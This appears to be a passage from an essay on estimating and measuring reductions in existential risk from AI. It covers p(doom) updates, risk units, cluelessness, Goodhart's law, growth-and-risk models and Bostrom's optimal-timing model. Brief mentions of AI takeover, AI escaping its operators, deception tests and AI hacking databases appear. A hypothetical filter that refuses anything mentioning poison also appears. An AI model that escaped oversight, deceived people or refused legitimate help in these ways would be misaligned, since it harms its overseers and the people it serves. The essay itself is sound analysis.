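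"The world became safer this year" and "this advance made the world safer" are separate claims, and either can be true without the other. A good method for detecting deception by AI systems could appear in the same year that two governments start a reckless race to build them. The method would have helped even if the world became more dangerous overall that year. Risk can also fall without any advance. Carlsmith points out that someone driving a long distance faces less remaining danger as the trip goes on, because less of the road is left.

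Some changes in p(doom) come from rethinking an earlier estimate, not from an advance or fresh news. Carlsmith once put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65 percent. Together these implied that if he ever faced such AI, he would be about 92 percent confident of surviving it. He realised he would be much more frightened than that, and decided that 5 percent was too low. Other revisions mix good and bad news. *My p(doom)*, a post on the EA Forum, describes becoming less confident that intelligence brings moral goodness, after AI systems hacked into other people's databases, but more confident that people would spot a misaligned system in time to stop it.

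A well-calibrated estimate should move often. If it starts at 20 percent and the truth eventually comes out, the squares of the changes along the way add up, on average, to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The square of a one-point change is 0.0001, so reaching that total would take about 1,600 one-point changes, or 80 a year for two decades. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* reaches the conclusion in its title by treating the estimate as a random walk. A commenter objected that reality may not unfold like one, and a few large jumps could indeed make up the same total. But news alone could still easily produce a drop of one or two points over a year.

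### Points, odds and microdooms

People also express changes in risk in several units, which can make the same change look large or small.

| Change in risk | Percentage points | Basis points | Microdooms | Odds of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 40% | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1:1 to 2:3 |
| 20% to 10% | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1:4 to 1:9 |
| 2% to 1% | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1:49 to 1:99 |

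The formula requires percentage points or some fixed fraction of them. "We halved the risk" describes both of the last two rows, though the change in one is ten times as large in percentage points. Odds are more useful for comparing how people respond to news. Evidence that is twice as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not doubles the odds, whatever they were before. It would move one person from 20 to 33 percent and another from 1 to about 2 percent, so they can agree on how strong the evidence is and still change their estimates by very different numbers of points.

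A basis point, a unit from finance, is a hundredth of a percentage point. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, and some effective altruists have proposed it for comparing careers and grants. With about 8 billion people alive, one microdoom of extinction risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Because the unit leaves out the value of the future, someone who expects 10^20 future people and someone who expects 10^40 can still agree on how many microdooms a project averts.

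But small units can make a guess look like a measurement. If 350 people work on AI safety and together reduce the risk by 10 percentage points, each averts 286 microdooms on average. If they reduce it by 0.1 percentage points, each averts about 3. Dividing by the number of people doesn't help us tell which estimate of the total reduction is right.

An estimate also needs a stated period. Suppose that humanity faces a 1 percent risk every year for a century, and that a project removes the whole risk for one year. If that were the only dangerous year, the project would avert 10,000 microdooms. Over the century, it averts only about 3,700, raising the chance of survival from 36.6 to 37.0 percent, because humanity could still perish in another year.

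### One world and no control group

Choosing a unit doesn't help us find the probabilities. Weather forecasters can look back at all the days to which they gave a 10 percent chance of rain and count how many were wet. An existential catastrophe happens at most once, and if it is extinction, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. If humanity survives, we still learn little about which forecast was better. A forecaster who gave catastrophe a 10 percent chance gave survival 90 percent, and one who gave catastrophe 50 percent gave survival 50 percent. Survival therefore favours the more optimistic forecast by only 1.8 to 1, slightly less than the 2 to 1 by which a single toss of heads favours a two-headed coin over a fair one.

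Researchers also can't observe the world without the advance. They can test a medicine by giving it to some patients and not others, but they have no second Earth where nobody invented a particular AI technique. People often misjudge what would have happened there. If a rival would have published the technique six months later, the advance's counterfactual effect is only that of having the technique six months early, which may be much smaller than the effect of having it at all.

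Other people's reactions make the baseline even harder to guess. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* quotes a speaker who said that well-meant warnings about AI risk may have helped create DeepMind and OpenAI and so accelerated AI. The speaker didn't insist that this had happened or that it was clearly bad. To settle both questions, we would need to know whether the same founders and investors would have turned to AI anyway, and how careful the leading companies would have been without the warnings.

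### Better for whom?

People who knew the probabilities exactly could still disagree about the sign because they value the outcomes differently. Suppose an advance changes the prospects as follows.

| Future | Without the advance | With the advance |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 20% | 10% |
| Survival in a poor condition | 40% | 55% |
| A flourishing future | 40% | 35% |

If a policy lowers the chance of a flourishing future by five percentage points and raises the chance of poor survival by fifteen, the chance of extinction falls by ten. Anyone who cares only about survival should welcome that policy. But if extinction counts as zero and a flourishing future is more than three times as good as poor survival, the five-point loss outweighs the fifteen-point gain. Total surveillance of all computing might have this effect if it worked and never ended.

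*Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (Bostrom, 2014) offers a rule, called maxipok, that avoids most of this trouble: "Maximize the probability of an OK outcome." In practice this means minimising total existential risk. Bostrom treats it as a rule of thumb with exceptions. For example, if some futures would be far worse than extinction, it could be right to accept slightly more existential risk to make them less likely. Maxipok also overlooks changes that would make a good future only somewhat better or worse.

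For people whose main concern is suffering, the exception may apply in most cases. *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?* discusses this problem for s-risks, or risks of suffering on an enormous scale. An empty universe contains no suffering, so work that helps humanity survive and spread could increase it. One reply is that survival gives humanity a chance to reflect for a long time before doing anything irreversible, which could be good even by the standards of people who put suffering first. The same reply includes a warning that people who have built careers in AI safety have a motive to believe the work helps.

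People also disagree about whose lives to count. Someone who gives weight to everyone who might ever live will usually accept a long delay for a small reduction in extinction risk, because almost everyone at stake hasn't been born yet. Someone who counts only people alive now has to weigh that reduction against deaths from old age and disease during the delay, a trade-off that Bostrom modelled in 2026. The two could accept identical forecasts and still disagree about whether the same advance does more good than harm.

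### Considerations that reverse the sign

Bostrom's talk is mainly about a different source of error. He describes a hiker who is carefully working out the best route and how much water to carry, then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, which makes those fine adjustments worthless. A "crucial consideration" is an idea or fact that would similarly call for a major change in a plan's direction, not just a small correction.

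Several of these in a row make a "deliberation ladder". Bostrom's example, partly based on Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, is about whether to fund nanotechnology:

1. It could improve medicine, manufacturing and energy, so fund it.
2. It could also produce new weapons of mass destruction, so don't.
3. Somebody will develop it anyway, and irresponsible people would make it more dangerous, so fund it.
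4. The responsible people are already ahead, and more money would leave them less time to prepare, so don't.
5. Serious preparation begins only when a big project does, and a project that starts earlier takes longer to finish, so fund it now to gain time.
6. Superintelligence could remove the dangers of nanotechnology, but nanotechnology couldn't remove the dangers of superintelligence, so superintelligence should come first. Oppose the funding.
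7. A small group that opposes the funding will barely affect it and will alienate scientists, so befriend them instead and encourage safeguards.

Bostrom sees no reason to think the ladder ends there. He gives a more everyday example, in which a secretary in Oxford's computer science department sets up a mailing list that saves everyone a little time. The list's largest effect on the world might be to make AI arrive slightly sooner, so the secretary may have made things worse on balance.

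A list of this kind exaggerates the problem by making every step look equally decisive. In the formula, each consideration would add or subtract some amount, and a late one might be too small to reverse the total. In an *AMA* (an "ask me anything" session) with Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about these problems, a questioner asked for a clear case in which people had good reason to be confident of one sign and then, after learning something, of the opposite one. The questioner doubted the proposed examples, including the early campaigns to raise awareness of AI risk, because it was never so obvious that those were good. This is a fair challenge to the more dramatic claims, but an estimate can be unreliable even if it never seemed certain, and Bostrom's advice fits that milder problem. He suggests avoiding hasty and irreversible actions, spending more on analysis, and changing one's estimates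 less than each new argument seems to justify, since another may follow.

### Are people clueless about the long run?

Some philosophers think overlooked arguments are only part of the problem. *Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) begins with the example of helping an old lady across the road. Helping her will slightly delay other people, which will change when some of them conceive and therefore which children are born. Those children will do things that matter far more than one safe crossing. These effects don't fade with time, and they are unlikely to cancel out, because the sum of many independent random effects tends to grow with the square root of their number. So nobody can be much more than 50 percent confident that helping will turn out better than not helping.

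Greaves argues that this kind of ignorance, which she calls simple cluelessness, is harmless. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible story in which *not* helping does. The two cancel in the expected value, even though the actual effects will not. The philosopher James Lenman objects to the underlying principle, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when no evidence favours one over another. Applied carelessly, it leads to contradictions. A book of unknown colour would have a one in two chance of being red if the options are "red" and "not red", but a much lower chance if each colour is a separate option. Greaves replies that such cases show only that the principle needs limits, and that doctors and scientists rely on versions of it all the time.

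Complex cluelessness is more serious. It arises when there are real reasons to expect large benefits, different reasons to expect large harms, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. The nets prevent deaths among young children, and good data support this. They also change the size of the population for decades, and outside funding for health care might weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. These further effects could be larger than the lives saved, and nobody knows whether they are good or bad overall. They don't have mirror images that cancel out, because the arguments that the world has too many people differ in kind from the arguments that it has too few. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) denies that simple and complex cases can be kept apart, and concludes that the problem is worse than Greaves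 believes.)

Most technical advances in AI are more like the bednets example than the old lady example. A method that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably could prevent accidents, but it could also make the systems more profitable and speed up development of the next generation.

One response Greaves explores is to replace a single probability with the set of all estimates that the evidence leaves open. The effect of an advance then becomes a range, such as "between 2 points more risk and 5 points less". Under the most permissive rule she considers, an action is acceptable unless some alternative does better on every estimate in the set. When the range includes zero, both pursuing the advance and leaving it alone would be acceptable, and the evidence would not support a measure that classified the advance as raising or lowering risk. This makes Yudkowsky's advice about close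 calls more precise.

*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) takes the argument to its extreme. To prefer one action for the sake of everyone, everywhere and at all times, a person needs grounds for thinking that an ideal reasoner who could add up all the consequences would prefer it too. DiGiovanni thinks people's picture of the consequences is always too coarse to provide such grounds, partly because there are many consequences nobody has thought of. If so, impartial concern for the world would give no reason to choose any action over any other, though honesty and compassion could still guide people.

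In reply to DiGiovanni, William MacAskill and Nate Soares suggest that unknown consequences can be treated as cancelling out, since nobody knows whether they are good or bad on balance. DiGiovanni answers that this ignorance doesn't imply an exact balance. Gregory Lewis argues that people's best guesses need only be slightly better than chance to be worth following. DiGiovanni sees no direct evidence that they are better than chance about the whole future of the cosmos. Richard Ngo points out that people also make everyday decisions with crude models and unknown possibilities, and nobody calls them clueless. DiGiovanni answers that people are clueless when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. He allows that they can trust their judgement when they understand how something works and have succeeded in similar cases.

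This last concession matters most for measuring safety. Nobody can show that an advance is good for the universe on balance, but a narrower question, such as whether a safeguard makes it harder for an AI system to escape its operators over the next few years, can sometimes be answered because engineers can understand and test the mechanism. Even a good answer, however, leaves open whether the safeguard also had larger effects elsewhere, such as persuading a company to build something more dangerous.

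### Proxies and Goodhart's law

In practice, anyone who wants to measure progress has to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that can't be measured. Bostrom compares this to chess. A chess program can't follow every line of play to the end of the game, so after a dozen moves or so it stops and scores the position by simple features, such as the remaining pieces, king safety and control of the centre. He thinks people who want to improve the long-term future need similar "signposts". A good signpost is easy to see, and there are strong reasons to believe that more of it is better. More "expected value" is certainly better, but no one can observe it. The number of people in a lecture hall is easy to count, but it's unclear whether a fuller hall makes the world better. Bostrom tentatively favours faster progress on controlling AI and more international cooperation, but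 he found it very hard to determine whether economic growth is good or bad for the long-term future.

A proxy can fail even when everyone is honest. Suppose companies' scores on a safety test depend equally on how safe their systems are and on luck. Then, on average, half of the winner's lead over a typical company is luck, and its systems are less safe than its score suggests.

Rewards make this worse, because a proxy stops tracking its target once people are rewarded for improving the proxy. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when a government tries to use them to control the economy. For example, a regulator might notice that careful companies build AI systems that refuse dangerous requests more often, and start rewarding companies for high refusal rates. The easiest way to get the reward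 may be to train a system to refuse anything that mentions poison. The refusal rate would rise, but a parent worried about poisoning would get no help, and a skilled poisoner who avoided the word would still get an answer. The regulator was right about the original pattern, but observed it when companies had nothing to gain from a high refusal rate.

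## Does faster progress make the transition safer?

The pace of progress is easier to measure than its safety. If faster progress reliably made the transition safer, or reliably made it more dangerous, anyone could judge an advance by how much it sped up progress, and ordinary growth statistics would be an indicator of safety. Yudkowsky has held both views. In 2000 he wanted AI as early as possible, so that it would arrive before nanotechnology, but by 2013 he was hoping for slow economic growth.

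### The 2013 argument over growth

In June 2013 Yudkowsky argued that slower economic growth would improve the chances of Friendly AI. He expected Friendly AI to depend on a deep theory in which each insight builds on the one before, so extra researchers couldn't shorten the work much. Unfriendly AI might instead come from many teams that each contribute a piece, and from greater computing power. For example, if the theory takes 30 years however many people work on it, and an unsafe AI takes 3,000 researcher-years, then 100 researchers would finish the unsafe AI at the same time as the theory. If a richer economy pays for 150 researchers, the unsafe AI arrives after 20 years, ten years before the theory is ready.

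Yudkowsky said he would rather unfriendly AI were due in 2055 than in 2035. He asked whether a conscientious person should pass up small chances to speed up economic growth. He had a few ideas for raising a country's growth rate, including a network of robotic electric cars, and felt reluctant to promote them. He did not propose sabotaging the economy, which he thought would achieve little and carry its own risks.

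Paul Christiano objected that the argument needs a long list of claims to all be true. He gave each claim at most an even chance, and all of them together less than 1 percent. Yudkowsky replied that almost anything looks improbable if a critic breaks it into enough steps and leaves out the alternative routes. Even a moon landing would look impossible if someone listed everything that supposedly had to go right.

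He put the odds at between 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 that the long-term future depends on the goals of a self-improving AI, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 that the problems of Friendly AI are the harder ones to divide among many people, and at least 10 to 1 that growth affects the very long run mainly through its effect on AI. If the three claims are independent and the odds of the last are exactly 10 to 1, the probability that all three are true is between 50 and 66 percent.

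Arithmetic alone can't explain such a large gap. Yudkowsky expected a single project to leap ahead of everyone else, in which case little matters except whether its builders have finished the theory. Christiano thought such a sudden leap unlikely. He also favoured growth in general, because he thought it speeds up what people are trying to do more than what merely happens to them. Education, government and every branch of research benefit. Ageing and natural disasters don't come any faster, and wars and accidents increase less than proportionally. As long as most people are trying to do good things, the balance should be positive.

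Yudkowsky asked exactly how less war or terrorism would help an AI project succeed, since terrorists would not outspend Google on research. Christiano answered that in a better-educated world, a team deciding whether to switch on a machine that might be unsafe is more likely to heed a sound argument for waiting. He also doubted that adding people makes a theory harder to finish in time, a claim people would not make about engineers working on a dam.

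Katja Grace accepted Yudkowsky's premises but reached the opposite conclusion. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. A researcher with better tools and fewer chores can follow a line of thought further before retiring and handing it over to someone who starts out ignorant. Growth would then make research *less* parallel, which favours whichever project depends on long chains of insight.

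Grace's point holds if the number of AI researchers stays fixed. But a richer economy can also draw people into the field, as the later boom in AI investment did, which brings back the parallel effort that Yudkowsky feared. Nobody in the debate had data on how well either kind of research divides among many workers. Yudkowsky ended less sure than he began, though he still leaned towards slower growth.

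### Speed and total risk

Some of the disagreement becomes clearer with a little calculus. Let *A* be the level of technology and *v* the speed at which it rises, so that a small step d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*v*. Suppose that at each level the world faces a hazard *h*(*A*), meaning a chance of existential catastrophe per year. The total hazard of getting from one level to another is then

total = ∫ *h*(*A*)/*v* d*A*

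and the chance of surviving the passage is e^(−total). Doubling the speed halves the total, because the world spends half as long at every dangerous level. This is a pure state risk, the kind that builds up for as long as a dangerous condition lasts.

Now let the yearly hazard depend on speed as well. If it is *h*(*A*) × *v*^*z* for some fixed number *z*, the total becomes

total = ∫ *h*(*A*) × *v*^(*z*−1) d*A*

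Speed therefore lowers the total when *z* is below 1 and raises it when *z* is above 1.

| How the yearly hazard responds to speed | *z* | Effect of doubling the speed on the total |
|---|---|---|
| No response (pure state risk) | 0 | Falls by half |
| Grows with the square root of speed | 0.5 | Falls by 29% |
| Grows in proportion to speed | 1 | No change |
| Grows with the square of speed | 2 | Doubles |

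When *z* = 1, the risk is a pure transition risk. If each new kind of experiment carries a fixed danger, the total danger is the same whether the experiments are run over ten years or twenty. For *z* to be above 1, faster progress has to make each step riskier. This could happen if a laboratory starts training a new AI system before anyone has finished studying the faults of the last one.

Most worlds contain both kinds of risk, so the best speed is neither the fastest nor the slowest possible. Suppose that at today's pace (*v* = 1) the state risks ahead add up to 4 percentage points of hazard, and risks with *z* = 2 add up to 1. The total is 4/*v* + *v*, or 5 points today. It falls to 4 at twice the pace and returns to 5 at four times the pace. If the two amounts are swapped, the total is 1/*v* + 4*v*, and halving the pace lowers it from 5 points to 4. An observer who knew the exact speed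 but not the mix of risks couldn't tell whether speeding up would lower the total.

The calculation also assumes that the dangerous period ends. If each new level of technology is at least as dangerous as the last, catastrophe is eventually certain, and faster progress only brings it sooner. Halting progress wouldn't prevent it either, unless the world stopped at a perfectly safe level, because even a 0.1% risk each year leaves less than a 50% chance of surviving 700 years.

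### Growth that pays for safety

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, circulating by 2019, Aschenbrenner gave an economic reason to expect the dangerous period to end. He proposed that humanity lives in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing it. On this account, faster growth raises the risk at first but improves the odds of long-run survival.

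The mechanism is the falling value of extra consumption. A second car adds less to a person's life than the first, while the value of staying alive to enjoy everything keeps rising. A richer society will therefore give up more consumption for safety. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, write the hazard in the original model as

*m* = constant × *C*^*ε* × *H*^(−*β*)

where *C* is consumption and *H* stands for "safety goods". If both double, the hazard is multiplied by 2^(*ε*−*β*). When *ε* is larger than *β*, balanced growth makes the world more dangerous, and safety spending has to outrun consumption to bring the hazard down. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that this may prove impossible if danger increases steeply with the size of the economy and research has rapidly diminishing returns.

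The economist Philip Trammell joined him for later versions. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) consider a "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which every technology speeds up equally. They argue that this should lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, because the world spends less time at each level of technology, as in the integral above, and sooner gains the wealth that pays for safety. The yearly hazard would rise and then fall as technology advances. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality follows the same pattern as countries grow richer.

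By December 2025 the paper also covered risks that come from change itself. The main result, according to an abstract of that version in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), is that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high", and that below that rate the world doesn't have to choose between consumption and safety. A passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) agrees with the table above. Bringing dangerous experiments forward leaves their total risk unchanged, but if the hazard is "strictly convex in the rate of experimentation" (*z* above 1), faster growth adds to it. Any state risk makes the best growth rate greater than zero.

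This is a good argument against assuming that standing still is safe, but a weaker one for hurrying AI, for two reasons. First, AI companies don't accelerate every sector equally, and rushing one technology can bring its dangers before other fields have developed protections against them. Second, the favourable result depends on good policy choices. In another abstract of the paper, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) make an exception for sufficiently extreme policy failures. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an EA Forum discussion of the first version, described a failure that seems likely, in which governments keep building dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich their citizens become.

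Some evidence shows rich countries buying more safety, as the theory predicts. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) notes that health's share of research spending has risen, and that the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules has risen since 1970. But most of this money protects the people who pay, or their neighbours. A company that makes AI safer bears the whole cost of protecting everyone on Earth, so willingness to pay for hospitals may be weak evidence of willingness to pay for AI safety.

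### What faster science is worth

Clancy's study tries to quantify the benefits and dangers of faster scientific progress. Science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also enable a terrorist to design a virus deadlier than any in nature. Clancy wrote the study as a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, a large funder that had to decide whether making science more productive was a good use of money.

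He first estimated the benefits alone. In his preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. He then added his own version of the "time of perils", which begins when the yearly risk from engineered viruses jumps, and asked how large the jump would have to be before faster science did more harm than good. If civilisation is certain to survive, faster science breaks even when the jump adds roughly 0.15 percent to the yearly death rate. With 8 billion people, that is 12 million extra deaths a year, about a fifth of the current number from all causes.

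For the size of the danger he turned to a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. Half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and half were specialists in the risks. They forecast alone, then in groups of their own kind, then in mixed groups, and revised their answers after each round of debate. Their final median forecasts for a pathogen that kills more than 1 percent of humanity within five years were these:

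| Forecast | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen | Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered pathogen | Specialists | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Natural pathogen | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Natural pathogen | Specialists | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

Both groups expected the engineered threat to overtake the natural one. But the death rates Clancy derived from the forecasts were well below 0.15 percent, so ordinary pandemics don't overturn the case for science.

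The risk of extinction might change whether faster science is worthwhile. The specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk about 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. On the specialists' figures, in one version of the model, it is better to leave science at its present pace if the whole future is worth more than 100 years of the world's current welfare. On the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more than that for the same to be true. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but the two groups' forecasts hadn't converged after months of debate, and the gap is far too wide to settle by averaging whether faster science does more good than harm.

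The study deliberately leaves out the dangers of AI because companies do most AI research, while the grants in question go mainly to universities. It does consider AI as a possible source of protection. If AI will soon provide defences against engineered viruses, a grant that speeds up biology may make those viruses possible sooner without making the defences available any earlier.

### How much risk would a planner accept?

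Growiec and Prettner ask the question about AI directly. They imagine a benevolent planner who chooses for all humanity whether to build transformative AI, meaning machines that do every economically valuable job better than people. Doom can come in two ways. Machines might take over the important decisions with the wrong goals, or they might start with good goals and later go wrong in a way that nobody can correct. With *p*₁ for the chance that such AI arrives, *p*₂ for a takeover, *p*₃ for bad goals and *p*₄ for good goals that can't be corrected, the total is

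p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

If all four are one half, p(doom) is about 19 percent.

In their main case the economy grows at 1.75 percent a year without a takeover and 30 percent a year with one, and the planner discounts the future at 3 percent a year. They find that the planner would accept a risk of immediate extinction only if it were below 0.28 percent. If extinction were certain but delayed, it would have to be at least 196 years away. (The two limits express the same trade, because at a 3 percent discount rate, everything after year 196 carries 0.28 percent of the total weight.)

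The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The parameter *θ* measures this, and is 1.5 in the main case. When *θ* is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, however wealthy people become. At *θ* = 1 there is no limit, and the acceptable risk rises from 0.28 percent to 45 percent. At *θ* = 0.7 the planner would accept any risk short of certain death, because the potential gain in wellbeing is infinite.

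Even the 0.28 percent depends heavily on how far today's consumption is above the bare minimum, the level at which the planner counts wellbeing as zero. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. This already gives them 99.5 percent of the greatest wellbeing the equations allow, so growth can add very little. If people today consumed 100 times the minimum instead, the acceptable risk under the same equations would be about 6 percent.

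A firmer finding is that the planner would give up a large share of consumption for safety even when the potential gain has no upper limit. At *θ* = 1, the planner would be willing to give up 87.5 percent of all consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of extinction at takeover. That percentage is no more reliable than the other figures, but the world spends so much less than this that Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that humanity invests far too little in alignment doesn't depend on the exact figure.

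### Surgery or Russian roulette

In the planner's world, humanity carries on indefinitely if nobody builds the machine. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that the people now alive would still die, as about 170,000 of them do every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette. He counts only the interests of existing people and leaves future generations for another paper.

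His first model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it.

1. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so the average person has roughly 40 years left.
2. A superintelligence with good aims might cure ageing, and everyone would then face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year.
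3. At that constant rate, people would live on average for another 1/0.0007 years, or about 1,400.
4. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, life expectancy after deciding to launch is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years.
5. This is more than 40 years whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, which is about 97 percent.

The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

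A patient can also postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. Bostrom's second model lets the risk of a launch fall by a constant fraction each year as safety research advances, while people go on dying at the usual rate. Write *m*₀ for the present death rate (1/40 a year), *m*₁ for the later one (1/1,400), *p*₀ for the risk of launching today and *r* for the continuous rate at which the risk shrinks. The delay that maximises life expectancy is

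*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if this comes out negative. Put another way, people should wait until the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*) and then go ahead. The formula gives these delays, in years:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.3 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 8.8 | 18.0 |
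| 10% | 0 | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 |
| 20% | 0 | 3.2 | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

The longest waits are in the middle rows, where safety improves at a moderate rate. When safety improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and when it barely improves, waiting adds little safety. This makes it hard to choose a policy based on the quality of safety research, since a breakthrough that doubles the rate of improvement can justify a longer or shorter delay depending on the starting rate.

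Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate, however. Before the first machine capable of superintelligence exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test it in confinement and perhaps use its abilities to help. Bostrom therefore expects weeks or months of very fast progress, about a year of fairly fast progress, and then diminishing returns. Extra time is most useful just after the machine is ready and before anyone releases it. Bostrom uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for the best plan in several of his scenarios, which is to speed up until the machine is ready and then pause before releasing it.

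He also adds safety tests to this model. The true risk at the start is unknown and could be anything from 1 to 99 percent, and a machine fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is then to launch early if the machine keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. The tests can distinguish a terrible machine from one that isn't obviously terrible, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. They are also useless if the people in charge will launch regardless of the results.

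### Is 97 percent an acceptable risk?

Bostrom's model shows that a launch would raise life expectancy up to a 97 percent chance of doom, on assumptions that ignore much of what matters. Readers soon mistook this threshold for a recommendation, and Bostrom replied that the model was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. His later models include some of the factors it ignored, such as people's reluctance to risk the life they have for a much longer one. He says that even these models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

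One reader challenged Bostrom with a parallel case, in which a machine would certainly kill 97 percent of humanity and give the other 3 percent lives of 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be the same as in Bostrom's gamble, yet almost everyone would call this monstrous. Bostrom's gamble is arguably worse, because if it fails nobody is left to have descendants. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, and that the lottery produces very unequal outcomes. Those points are fair, but they don't address the loss of descendants, whom his paper deliberately excludes.

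The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was angrier. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Bostrom of arguing for acceleration while leaving himself able to deny it by saying he was only exploring one ethical view. Häggström also objects that this view measures people's wellbeing but mostly ignores what they want, and many people want humanity to continue after they die. His other objection is that it takes no account of consent. He would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a step, and he finds no mention of this in Bostrom's paper.

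Bostrom argues that a young person's wish to save a grandparent roughly balances an old person's wish to protect a grandchild. But both of those relatives are already alive, and even a modest concern for people not yet born changes the answer a lot. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent of its value each year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's formula is after about 9 years, when the risk is still 32 percent. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, they could wait about 22 years, by which time the risk would be 16 percent.

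Other readers objected that the paper treats superintelligence as nearly the only way to escape an early death. Bostrom does consider ordinary medical progress, and says that if people could be confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI. Fewer people would die during that wait than during a ten-year delay today. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and a person of 30 has much more reason to wait for one than a person of 80. So even among people alive today, the same advance in AI can be good for one person and bad for another.

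### The facts that would settle it

Much of this dispute is about values, but three facts would do a lot to determine whether speed helps.

Whether faster progress makes the transition safer depends most on how safety improves with time. If researchers learn mainly by thinking, as Yudkowsky assumed in 2013, every extra year before dangerous AI arrives makes the transition safer. If they learn mainly by examining advanced systems, a general slowdown delays both the lessons and the danger, and only a pause at the right moment helps. Current research includes both kinds of work. Mathematical work on AI goals doesn't require a powerful system, but tests for deception can't get far without one.

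Next comes the risk of waiting. Bostrom's patients die at a rate of 2.5 percent a year, which makes delay expensive. For someone who cares only whether humanity survives, those deaths don't count, and the cost of delay is the yearly chance of existential catastrophe from everything other than AI. Bostrom credits a 2021 model by D. Binder with the corresponding rule, under which the launch should wait until the yearly improvement in the odds of success has fallen to the level of this background risk. For an AI risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the results are:

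| Yearly cost of waiting | Best delay | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (ordinary deaths, Bostrom's model) | 9 years | 19% |
| 1% (existential risk from other causes) | 17 years | 9% |
| 0.1% | 38 years | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 59 years | 0.1% |

If natural disasters were the only threat, the yearly risk would be far below the bottom row. Growiec and Prettner think humanity could expect to survive them for at least a few hundred thousand years, and that nuclear and biological weapons shorten this by a factor of perhaps ten or a hundred. That would put the yearly risk near the bottom row, where a long delay looks attractive. But the calculation overstates the benefit of delay because it assumes safety research will keep improving at 10 percent a year for half a century, which is unlikely. The background risk may also rise during the delay if existing AI helps people make weapons.

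Finally, a delay may build up unused computing power. Suppose governments halt the training of new AI systems for three years but chips and algorithms keep improving. When the halt ends, developers can jump straight to systems that would otherwise have taken several steps to reach, and society has no chance to learn from the steps in between. The earlier formula shows when this matters. Covering four units of progress at a steady pace takes four years. Waiting three years and then covering all four units in the fourth year takes the same time, but progress in that last year is four times as fast. The total hazard is the same if the yearly hazard grows in proportion to speed, but four times as high if it grows with the square of speed.

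A halt that also covered chips and algorithms would avoid the jump, but governments would have to watch far more of the economy to enforce it. Bostrom warns that an apparatus powerful enough to enforce such a halt could push the world towards totalitarianism.

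## Does it matter which technologies arrive first?

The world is safer if vaccines arrive before engineered viruses than if they arrive afterwards, even if research moves at the same overall pace. Many writers on existential risk therefore care more about the order in which technologies arrive than about the overall speed of progress.

### Speeding up protection

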